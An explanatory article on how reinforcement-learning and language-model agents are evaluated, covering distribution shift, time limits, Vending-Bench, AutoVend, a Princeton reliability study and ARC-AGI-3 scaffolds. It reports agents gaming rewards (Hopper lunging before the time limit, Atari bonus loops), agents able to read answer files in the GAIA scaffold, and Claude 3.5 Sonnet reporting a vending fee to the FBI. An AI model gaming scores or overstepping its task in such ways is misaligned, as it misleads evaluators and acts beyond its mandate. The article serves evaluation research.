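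Their analysis follows the score $z_v$ that determines the probability $\pi(v)$ of choosing a word $v$. With learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A(v)$, the expected change in one update is

$$\mathbf{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\left[(1-\pi(v))A(v) - \sum_{u \ne v}\pi(u)A(u)\right]$$

If the advantage is the reward minus the expected reward, the advantages average to zero and the formula reduces to $\eta\,\pi(v)A(v)$. Suppose the model chooses among three words, and the best one is rare:

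| Word | Reward | Early probability | Early $\pi(v)A(v)$ | Late probability | Late $\pi(v)A(v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 60% | +0.114 | 98% | 0 |
| Poor | 0 | 39% | −0.121 | 1% | −0.005 |
| Best | 1 | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.005 |

Early in training, the good word's score rises about 16 times as fast as the best word's. The best word's probability falls slightly even though its score rises, because probabilities depend on how the scores compare. Once the good word dominates, its reward is no better than expected, so its score stops rising and the best word then becomes more likely. A researcher who stops early would conclude that training narrows the model's range, even though the range could widen with further training.

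The widening happens only if the model still occasionally produces the best word. At a probability of 1%, the word appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers. At one in a million, it appears in about one group in 62,500, so a realistic training budget may run out before the model has learned anything from it. To preserve such rare options, Yao and colleagues suggest learning only from answers that score below their group's average. In their experiments, this gave competitive results and largely kept the original model's diversity.

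## Performance over long operation

After training, an agent may work for far longer than anyone tested it. Its scores can fall even if its policy stays fixed, because the conditions around it change. This differs from policy collapse, in which further training damages the policy.

*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents that have the same average return of 10 under a worsening distribution shift, a growing difference between the conditions they trained in and those they now meet. The first agent keeps its performance, the second declines slowly, and the third starts highest and ends lowest. Over 100 episodes, for example, the first might earn 10 every time while the second falls evenly from 12 to 8 and the third from 16 to 4. Their averages over the first 25 episodes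 would be 10, 11.5 and 14.5, so in a test that stopped there, the agent that ends up worst would rank first.

### Adding a shift on purpose

Fujimoto and colleagues propose one procedure for shifts that the experimenter controls and another for shifts that nobody controls. They compare the controlled procedure to a car crash test:

1. Run the trained agent under familiar conditions, with ten random seeds.
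2. Introduce the shift at a chosen moment and keep recording.
3. Run the same agent with the same seeds again, but without the shift. These runs are the control group.
4. Calculate the *difference-in-differences*, which is the change in the shifted runs minus the change in the control runs.

With $\bar{X}$ as the average return before or after the chosen moment, the formula is

$$\text{DiD} = \left(\bar{X}^{\text{shift}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{X}^{\text{shift}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar{X}^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{X}^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

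Suppose the average return drops from 20 to 12 in the shifted runs and from 20 to 19 in the control runs. The effect of the shift is $(12 - 20) - (19 - 20) = -7$. Comparing only the shifted runs before and after would give −8, which includes a point that the agent would have lost anyway. Because the seeds match, both groups behave identically until the shift, so the two "before" averages cancel and the effect is $12 - 19$.

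Fujimoto and colleagues plot the raw scores, the difference at each episode and the running total of the differences. They rank algorithms by the final total, which favours agents that score low even without the shift. If one agent drops from 100 points to 60 and another scores 10 with or without the shift, the second ranks higher, although the first still scores six times as much.

This may have affected their Atari experiment. They used agents from a public collection, some trained with PPO and others with A2C, a related but simpler algorithm. Each agent played 100 rounds of each of nine games. Halfway through, an attack began to alter the screen, changing each pixel by an amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that most disturbs the network. Score losses generally grew with $\epsilon$. PPO usually lost at least as much as A2C, and far more in Q\*bert and Space Invaders under the strongest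 attacks. A2C lost nothing in Asteroids and Road Runner. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the A2C agents are more robust to constant attacks. But the PPO agents score higher in every game without attacks, so they also had more to lose.

In a second experiment, five PPO agents managed buildings on a shared electricity grid, and all received a penalty if the voltage left the permitted range. Replacing one or two of them with agents from another trained group had little effect on performance, but replacing three sharply reduced it. A single untrained replacement reduced it more than three trained ones did. Each group came from one training run and the ten seeds varied only the test, so another pair of groups might tolerate more or fewer replacements.

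The exact match between the groups depends on a deterministic environment. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover other environments, and that even identical seeds can give different results on a graphics processor. A comparison with a control group can still work in a random environment, as it does in medicine, but it needs enough runs for chance differences to average out. Even in a deterministic environment, the two games diverge once the shift begins, so part of the gap for any one seed may be due to luck.

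They also assume that an agent's scores show no trend before the shift. This matters less with a control group, because any decline that would have happened anyway appears there too, like the lost point in the example. It matters a great deal for a single robot in a single building, which has no control group.

### Forecasting a decline

When nobody controls the shift, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend extending the agent's recent trend into the future. They use Holt's damped trend method, which keeps a running estimate of the level $\ell_t$ and the slope $b_t$. Each new score $y_t$ differs from the forecast made one episode earlier by an error $e_t$, and the method corrects both estimates by a fraction of that error:

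$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad \hat{y}_t = \ell_{t-1} + \phi\, b_{t-1}$$

$$\ell_t = \hat{y}_t + \alpha\, e_t, \qquad b_t = \phi\, b_{t-1} + \alpha\beta\, e_t$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + b_t \sum_{i=1}^{h} \phi^i$$

The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how quickly the level and the slope respond to new scores. The last line forecasts the score $h$ episodes ahead. The damping factor $\phi$, which is below 1, makes the slope shrink the further ahead the forecast goes.

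Damping prevents forecasts of endless improvement, but it also makes forecasts of decline too mild if the decline is steady. Suppose an agent's level is 10 and it loses 0.1 points per episode. At that rate it will reach zero after 100 episodes, but the damped forecast for that point is 5.75 with $\phi = 0.98$ and 9.1 with $\phi = 0.9$. The method could therefore give a reassuring forecast for the third hypothetical agent.

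Fujimoto and colleagues draw a 99% prediction interval around the forecast, which is the range that should contain 99% of future scores. They chose 99% because 95% intervals from this method tend to be too narrow. One algorithm counts as significantly better than another only if its forecast is higher and the intervals don't overlap. This is a strict test for agents with erratic scores. If two agents average 20 and 15 points with a standard deviation of 3, their intervals run from about 12 to 28 and from 7 to 23. More data would establish that the averages differ, but the intervals would still overlap.

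Fujimoto and colleagues tested this procedure on Atari with attacks at random moments. PPO's forecasts were generally higher than A2C's, but the intervals were clearly separate only in Pong. This reverses the order found under constant attack. They suggest that PPO recovers whenever the screen is normal. The two procedures also rank agents by different measures, the first by how much they lose and the second by how much they are likely to score.

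These experiments are a weak test of the forecasts. The chance of an attack stayed the same throughout, and the agents had finished training, so there was no gradually worsening shift to detect. Fujimoto and colleagues also do not report whether later scores fell inside the intervals. Researchers could check this by recording 100 more episodes than they use for the forecast.

### What a time limit hides

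Long operation can also mean running one episode past its usual time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how a limit changes the best policy. An agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 point but puts it in a trap where it loses 1 point on every later step. If the agent knows when the episode ends, it should wait and jump on the last step, for a return of 1. If the episode then ran for ten more steps, the same policy would have a return of −9.

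Pardo and colleagues saw something similar with Hopper, the one-legged body, when they limited episodes to 300 steps and told the agent how much time remained. It learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have led to a fall. This is good technique in a race, but if the limit exists only for the researcher's convenience and the robot is supposed to keep moving, it is a degenerate strategy that raises the score.

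Time limits can also distort what an agent learns. Many algorithms adjust their estimate of a state's value towards a target $y$, calculated from the reward $r$ and the estimated value $\hat{v}(s')$ of the next state. Pardo and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of ending:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended, for example by a fall} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time ran out} \end{cases}$$

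They describe treating a time cutoff like a true ending as a common mistake. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for as long as it stays upright, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it never falls, each state is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. When time runs out, the correct target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, but an algorithm that treats the cutoff as a fall uses a target of 1. It then trains on conflicting targets for the same posture.

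With the correction, a PPO agent trained on Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Short training episodes therefore don't prevent long operation, but only a long test can confirm that an agent is capable of it. The body and the ground stayed the same throughout this test, so it demonstrates endurance but not robustness to a shift in conditions.

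On Atari, researchers have usually ended each game after five or 30 minutes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that in easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies, so its score mostly depends on the time allowed. Several algorithms have almost identical published scores there because all of them reached the limit. Toromanoff and colleagues compared Rainbow with Rainbow-IQN, their combination of Rainbow and IQN, under three limits. Here 0% stands for random play and 100% for the human world record:

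| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Removing the limit more than doubled the gap between the two means, from 2.8 to 6.4 percentage points, but hardly changed the medians. The extra time mainly helped in a few games that the agents could play almost indefinitely. In Asteroids, all five Rainbow-IQN runs reached that level of play, but none of the Rainbow runs did. For most games, Toromanoff and colleagues could do only one run per algorithm.

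Unlimited play also caused problems. In BattleZone, a bug can freeze the game so that even 20 hours of random actions neither earn a reward nor end the game. In Asterix, the score resets at one million, so an almost perfect player can finish with any score below that. To deal with frozen games, Toromanoff and colleagues end an episode after five minutes without a reward. They also set an overall limit of 100 hours.

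The five-minute rule doesn't stop an agent that keeps collecting small rewards forever. In Bank Heist, the agent found that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and it spent the whole game collecting that bonus. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in four other games. An agent that collects one such bonus every ten seconds gets 180 of them in half an hour and 36,000 in 100 hours. Removing the time limit exposes differences between agents that can keep playing, but it also gives more credit to this kind of loop.

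Atari agents have improved since 2019, and one has beaten the usual human baseline in all 57 games, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). The review still rejects the word "superhuman" for such agents, partly because they learn much less efficiently than people. The usual baseline is also low. On a scale where the baseline player scores 100%, Toromanoff and colleagues put the median world record at 4,400%.

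### Running a vending business

Long tests of language-model agents often simulate a business, in which costs accumulate whether or not the agent acts. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent runs one vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent to restock the machine. Its score is its final net worth (cash plus unsold stock). The model's context holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

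Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each and had one person do the task once:

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most overall, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Gemini 1.5 Flash finished above $500 on average because one run did well, while the other four failed within days.

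Limiting messages instead of days also makes the scores hard to compare. The person made a profit of $344 in 67 days, or $5.14 a day. The o3-mini model made more, $407 on average, but its runs averaged at least 86 days, so it made at most $4.73 a day. Simulated time also moves only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that never used one should keep its $500, and four of the nine models averaged less than that.

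Failures usually began when an agent tried to restock on the morning of an expected delivery, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often strayed from the task instead. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so nothing happened. Agents rarely recovered, although one based on Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually noticed that its products had arrived and began selling again.

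Backlund and Petersson checked whether failures began when the model's memory filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. With nine averages, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the correlation alone can't rule out a strong link. Better evidence against one comes from the many runs that failed at other times, and from an experiment in which GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

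The current version runs for a full simulated year, so an agent no longer gains an advantage by letting little time pass. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists other changes, including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the year-end money balance, averaged over five runs. Because unsold stock no longer counts, an agent that plans for the end date should stop reordering shortly before it, much as the Hopper agent threw itself forward.

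TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes this figure to a competitive version of the test, but TechFeed gives a separate result of about $7,000 for that version. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, although this is a calculation, not a real person's score. Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as a step back in performance.

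Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, test more recent models on a larger business. One agent manages 20 machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Shi and colleagues based the demand for each product on real sales records, but had to assume how customers react to prices. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales and restocks every week. The table gives final net assets in thousands of yuan:

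| | Mean | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | (one run) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

All 15 runs with language models made a profit, but only the three with GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule-based program. Consistent results did not always mean high profits. Profits varied by only about 11% of the average for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but GPT-6.1 Sol made more than four times as much. Every run took place in the same simulated world, so these figures don't show how much results would vary under different conditions.

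The agents in AutoVend generally kept trading, unlike many in the original Vending-Bench, but their growth slowed. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew less per day between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Shi and colleagues caution that weather, holidays and stock levels also changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse. The rule-based program could serve as a rough control because it faced the same weather and holidays. Subtracting its change in growth from each agent's, as in difference-in-differences, would remove much of the effect of weather and holidays. Differences in stock would remain, because each agent's stock results from its own earlier decisions.

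Individual runs do contain clear mistakes late in the run. One Kimi K3 agent ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, even though some had stopped selling. It ordered 80 more units of one such product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. Unexpired stock counts toward the score at its purchase price, even if it isn't selling. On day 163, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. It corrected the error by sending those three to one machine, but made the same four impossible requests on day 168.

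## Repeating and perturbing tests of language-model agents

The uneven results in Vending-Bench came from long simulations, but language-model agents also vary from run to run on tasks that take only minutes. A benchmark that allows one attempt per task can't measure this variation. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each task five times, then ran the tasks again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

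Rabanser and colleagues used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors. Their twelve measures fall into four groups: consistency (whether repeated runs agree), robustness (whether performance survives small changes), predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (whether the agent breaks rules, and how badly). They borrowed these groups from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't rely on average performance alone.

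### Repeating the same task

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task, each time it tries. Two common measures separate them. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an agent solves task $t$ with probability $p_t$ and the attempts are independent, the averages over $T$ tasks are

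$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^k$$

The first measure suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as the retrying agents did on HumanEval by using the example tests. The second suits customer service, where everyone who makes the same request should get the right answer.

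Rabanser and colleagues also calculate *outcome consistency*:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2\hat{p}_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that solved task $t$. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, which is largest at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. In the long run, the two agents have these scores:

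| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

A developer can find out which tasks agent A fails and assign those to a person. Agent B will solve almost any task if given enough attempts, but the developer can't rely on it to solve any particular task on a single attempt.

An agent that fails every task every time also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, comes close to this. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761. The accuracy figure fits three runs per task, not the five in the paper. It equals 16 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives 20.5%. With three runs, a task scores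 1 if all three agree and 1/9 if they don't. A score of 0.761 therefore means that seven of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and that the agent failed at least 16 of the others every time.

The same arithmetic works for a stronger model, GPT-5.5. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829, which means five tasks had mixed results. The agent must have solved 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs and 23 or 24 at least once, so its pass^3 is about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%.

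A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is, because a few runs can agree by luck. With $K$ runs, the expected score of a task is

$$\mathbf{E}\left[(2\hat{p}-1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

Agent B would average 0.23 with five runs and 0.36 with three, far above its long-run value of 0.04. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

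The first public version of the paper calculated this measure incorrectly. It used the variance estimate meant for inferring a population from a sample, which for five runs is 1.25 times $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, and divided it by $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. For any task with mixed results, subtracting this ratio from 1 gave $-0.25$, which the formula replaced with zero. A task solved in four of five runs therefore scored 0, the same as one solved in two or three. It now scores 0.36. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, explains the correction and credits four readers with spotting the mistake.

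The runs differed even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so that the model would always pick the most probable next word. Rounding errors vary with how a provider's servers group requests, and if they change one word early in a task, the agent can go on to take different steps.

### Different paths to the same result

Two runs can succeed in different ways, which matters to someone who has to audit the agent or pay for it. *Trajectory consistency* compares the runs with two scores. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. The second compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an airline agent looks up the customer, looks up the booking, changes the flight and charges the card, and in a second run does the two look-ups in reverse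 order. The first score is 1 because the frequencies are identical. The second is 0.5 because two of the four actions have to be replaced to make the sequences match.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for frequency but only 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a weakness in planning. However, the score for order can by definition never be higher than the score for frequency, because whenever two runs use different actions, their sequences differ at least as much. Only the size of the gap is therefore a finding. A different order is also often harmless, as with the two look-ups.

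*Resource consistency* measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs of the same task. It divides the standard deviation of each by its mean, averages these ratios, and raises $e$ to the negative of that average. An average variation of 20% gives a score of $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. On GAIA, the agents score between 0.54 and 0.77, which corresponds to an average variation of roughly 25% to 60%.

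### Reworded requests, faulty tools and new formats

For robustness, the researchers change the conditions and compare accuracy before and after:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\, 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 45% scores 0.75. The ratio compares totals, so if a change breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, the agent still scores 1. Because the ratio is capped at 1, a chance drop below the original success rate lowers the score, but a chance rise above it has no effect.

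Three kinds of change each get a score of their own:

- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4o rewrites every instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Faults.** A program interferes with the agent's tools, for example by simulating timeouts, server errors and refused connections.
- **Format.** The tools return the same information in another form. A departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, the names of data fields change, and an extra layer of labels surrounds the reply.

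The changes are meant to keep the task the same, as in the experiments with easier Atari games, but this is harder to ensure with language. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. The format test combines several changes at once, so a lower score can't be traced to any one of them.

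Tool faults caused few failures. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's GAIA page, shows that 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools were faulty. GPT-5.2 kept only 62%, although it lost nothing on τ-bench. When formats changed, every agent kept at least 91% of its accuracy on GAIA.

The fault test is milder than it sounds, however. It interferes with 20% of calls, and the paper's description has the agent retry them. In the published pseudocode, the program that creates the fault does the retrying itself. It makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the agent sees a fault only if all three fail. The share of calls with a visible fault is then

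$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

An agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in about 19% of its runs, compared with 89% if all the faults reached it. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can cope with unreliable tools.

Paraphrases separate the models much more clearly than technical failures do. On GAIA, one agent loses no accuracy, while Claude 3 Haiku keeps only 66% of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents that handle technical failures well still do worse when the wording changes. Few faults reach the agents, however, so the contrast may partly reflect a weaker fault test. For most of the leading models, wording mattered less on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that its short list of tools limits the effect of a misreading, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different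 web search.

Small numbers are a reason for caution here too. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 has a paraphrase score of 0.872, which is consistent with 41 successes instead of 47. Two tasks with three runs each could account for that difference of six.

### Confidence and broken rules

When an agent finishes a task, the researchers ask it how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Calibration* measures whether the stated confidence matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is the probability that a success received higher confidence than a failure, and guessing gives 0.5. The *Brier score* combines the two, with $c_i$ as the confidence and $y_i$ as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

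$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \frac{(c_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (c_T - y_T)^2}{T}$$

Suppose two agents each solve 70% of their tasks. The first always reports 70% confidence. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.79, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers to check. The second reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration is only 0.88, because its confidence is too low on the tasks it solves and too high on those it fails, but its discrimination is perfect and its Brier score is 0.97. The second agent's confidence is far more useful for deciding which answers to check.

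Calibration has improved in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA (79.2%) has the lowest discrimination of all 15 agents (0.57). Its overall confidence is a reasonable guide to its overall success rate, but its confidence in a particular answer is little help in predicting whether that answer is correct.

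To measure safety, GPT-4o checks the record of each run for violations of a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. The share of runs with a violation is multiplied by the average severity of the violations, and the result is subtracted from 1 to give the score. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its runs and scored 0.96, while Claude 3 Haiku broke one in 64% and scored 0.55. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

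Rabanser and colleagues report that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but this depends partly on how they converted scores to weights. GPT-4o rates severity from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high. The formula gives these ratings only the medium weight (0.5), and gives those described as medium the low weight (0.25).

### Two years of models

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety stays out of it, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. These are the results for three of the models:

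| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

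Rabanser and colleagues find that, across 15 models, 24 months of development brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled while outcome consistency hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku ties for the highest outcome consistency on GAIA because it regularly fails. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't.

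The gains in reliability look small partly because of the scale. An agent that fails 80% of its tasks already scores about 0.7 for reliability, which leaves less room for improvement than there is in accuracy. Measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score, reliability still improved less than accuracy, though the difference is modest on τ-bench. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy on that benchmark rose by 74% of the distance and reliability by 63%. On GAIA, the figures are 57% and 32%.

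The score also partly depends on accuracy, although the paper presents its dimensions as independent of capability. Under the Brier formula, an agent that always reports 100% confidence loses one point for each failure, so its Brier score equals its accuracy. More accurate models can therefore score higher on reliability without getting better at judging their own work.

The Princeton University dashboard covers the same models as the paper. It has no results for models released after May 2026, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

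### Whether capable agents need a separate measure

Improving an agent's accuracy does not necessarily make it more reliable. At any accuracy below 100%, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developers can identify, while another fails on different tasks each time. An accurate agent may also do badly when a user rewords the request. An agent that solved every task would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence, so one could argue that reliability will follow as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

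The objection holds only when an agent is close to perfect, and the formula for outcome consistency shows how close. An agent with accuracy $a$ has a consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$, the value when every task has the same success rate. At 63% accuracy, close to that of GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the minimum is only 0.07, so the agent could have almost any level of consistency. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Even at 90%, an agent's chance of solving a task five times out of five can be anywhere from 59% to 90%. That range matters much more to a company that lets the agent issue refunds unsupervised than to a programmer who reviews each suggestion.

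A second objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. Someone looking for ideas wants different answers from each run, and an agent that varies its approach may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues let users drop or reweight the measures that don't fit their purpose. This makes the individual scores more useful than the overall one, since users with different weights could rank the same agents differently.

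The researchers also list limits of their study. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the perturbations leave out common events such as database upgrades. The safety scores rely on a language model's judgement. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use, where a higher temperature sometimes gives better results. The researchers also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working loop, for each benchmark.

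### The scaffold as part of the test

The GAIA scaffold had faults that could raise or lower scores. Each task came with a file containing the correct answer, in a folder the agent could open. Agents also found copies of the answers on public websites. But a missing software component made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. The Princeton team fixed these problems for the final version of the paper.

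A scaffold without such faults can still lower a model's score. Princeton University's *HAL*, the front page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the leaderboard's CORE-Bench benchmark with a scaffold built on Anthropic's Claude Code than with the Princeton team's own. After also correcting some grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved.

The clearest comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, obtained with two scaffolds that it calls harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them as follows:

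| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model carries forward | Notes that it chooses to keep | Its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, with long histories condensed |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost | $26,000 | $19,000 |

The Standard harness works the same way for every provider's models, so its score is the one to use for comparing them. It measures how well a model plays when it must decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. Its score measures how well a model plays with those features, which is closer to what a customer who switches them on would get. Both scores depend on how memory is managed as well as on the model.

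Memory made a larger difference than extra reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the cases it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was more than three times as fast with the adapter, plausibly because it didn't have to work out again what it had already understood.

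OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the results of using two settings, one that preserves the model's reasoning and one that condenses long histories. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

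Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's release compared its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. When both models use that harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The other 37 points of Astra's 99.9% come from changing the harness.

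## Inspecting what the agent does

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, don't show how it played the games. To find out, researchers have to record what an agent does as well as what it scores. Patterson and colleagues compare this to an animal laboratory, where researchers study how a rat learns and explores by timing its run through a maze, counting its wrong turns and noting how frustrated it seems.

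Counting moves works in the corridor too. With $\gamma = 1$ and the dock on the right, a robot that moves at random, one that follows the lamp and one that always moves right all score 1. The random robot makes about 40 moves to the left before it arrives, while the other two make none. But those two have identical records of five moves through the same cells, so we can tell them apart only by changing the environment.

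### Compromised computers that the reward misses

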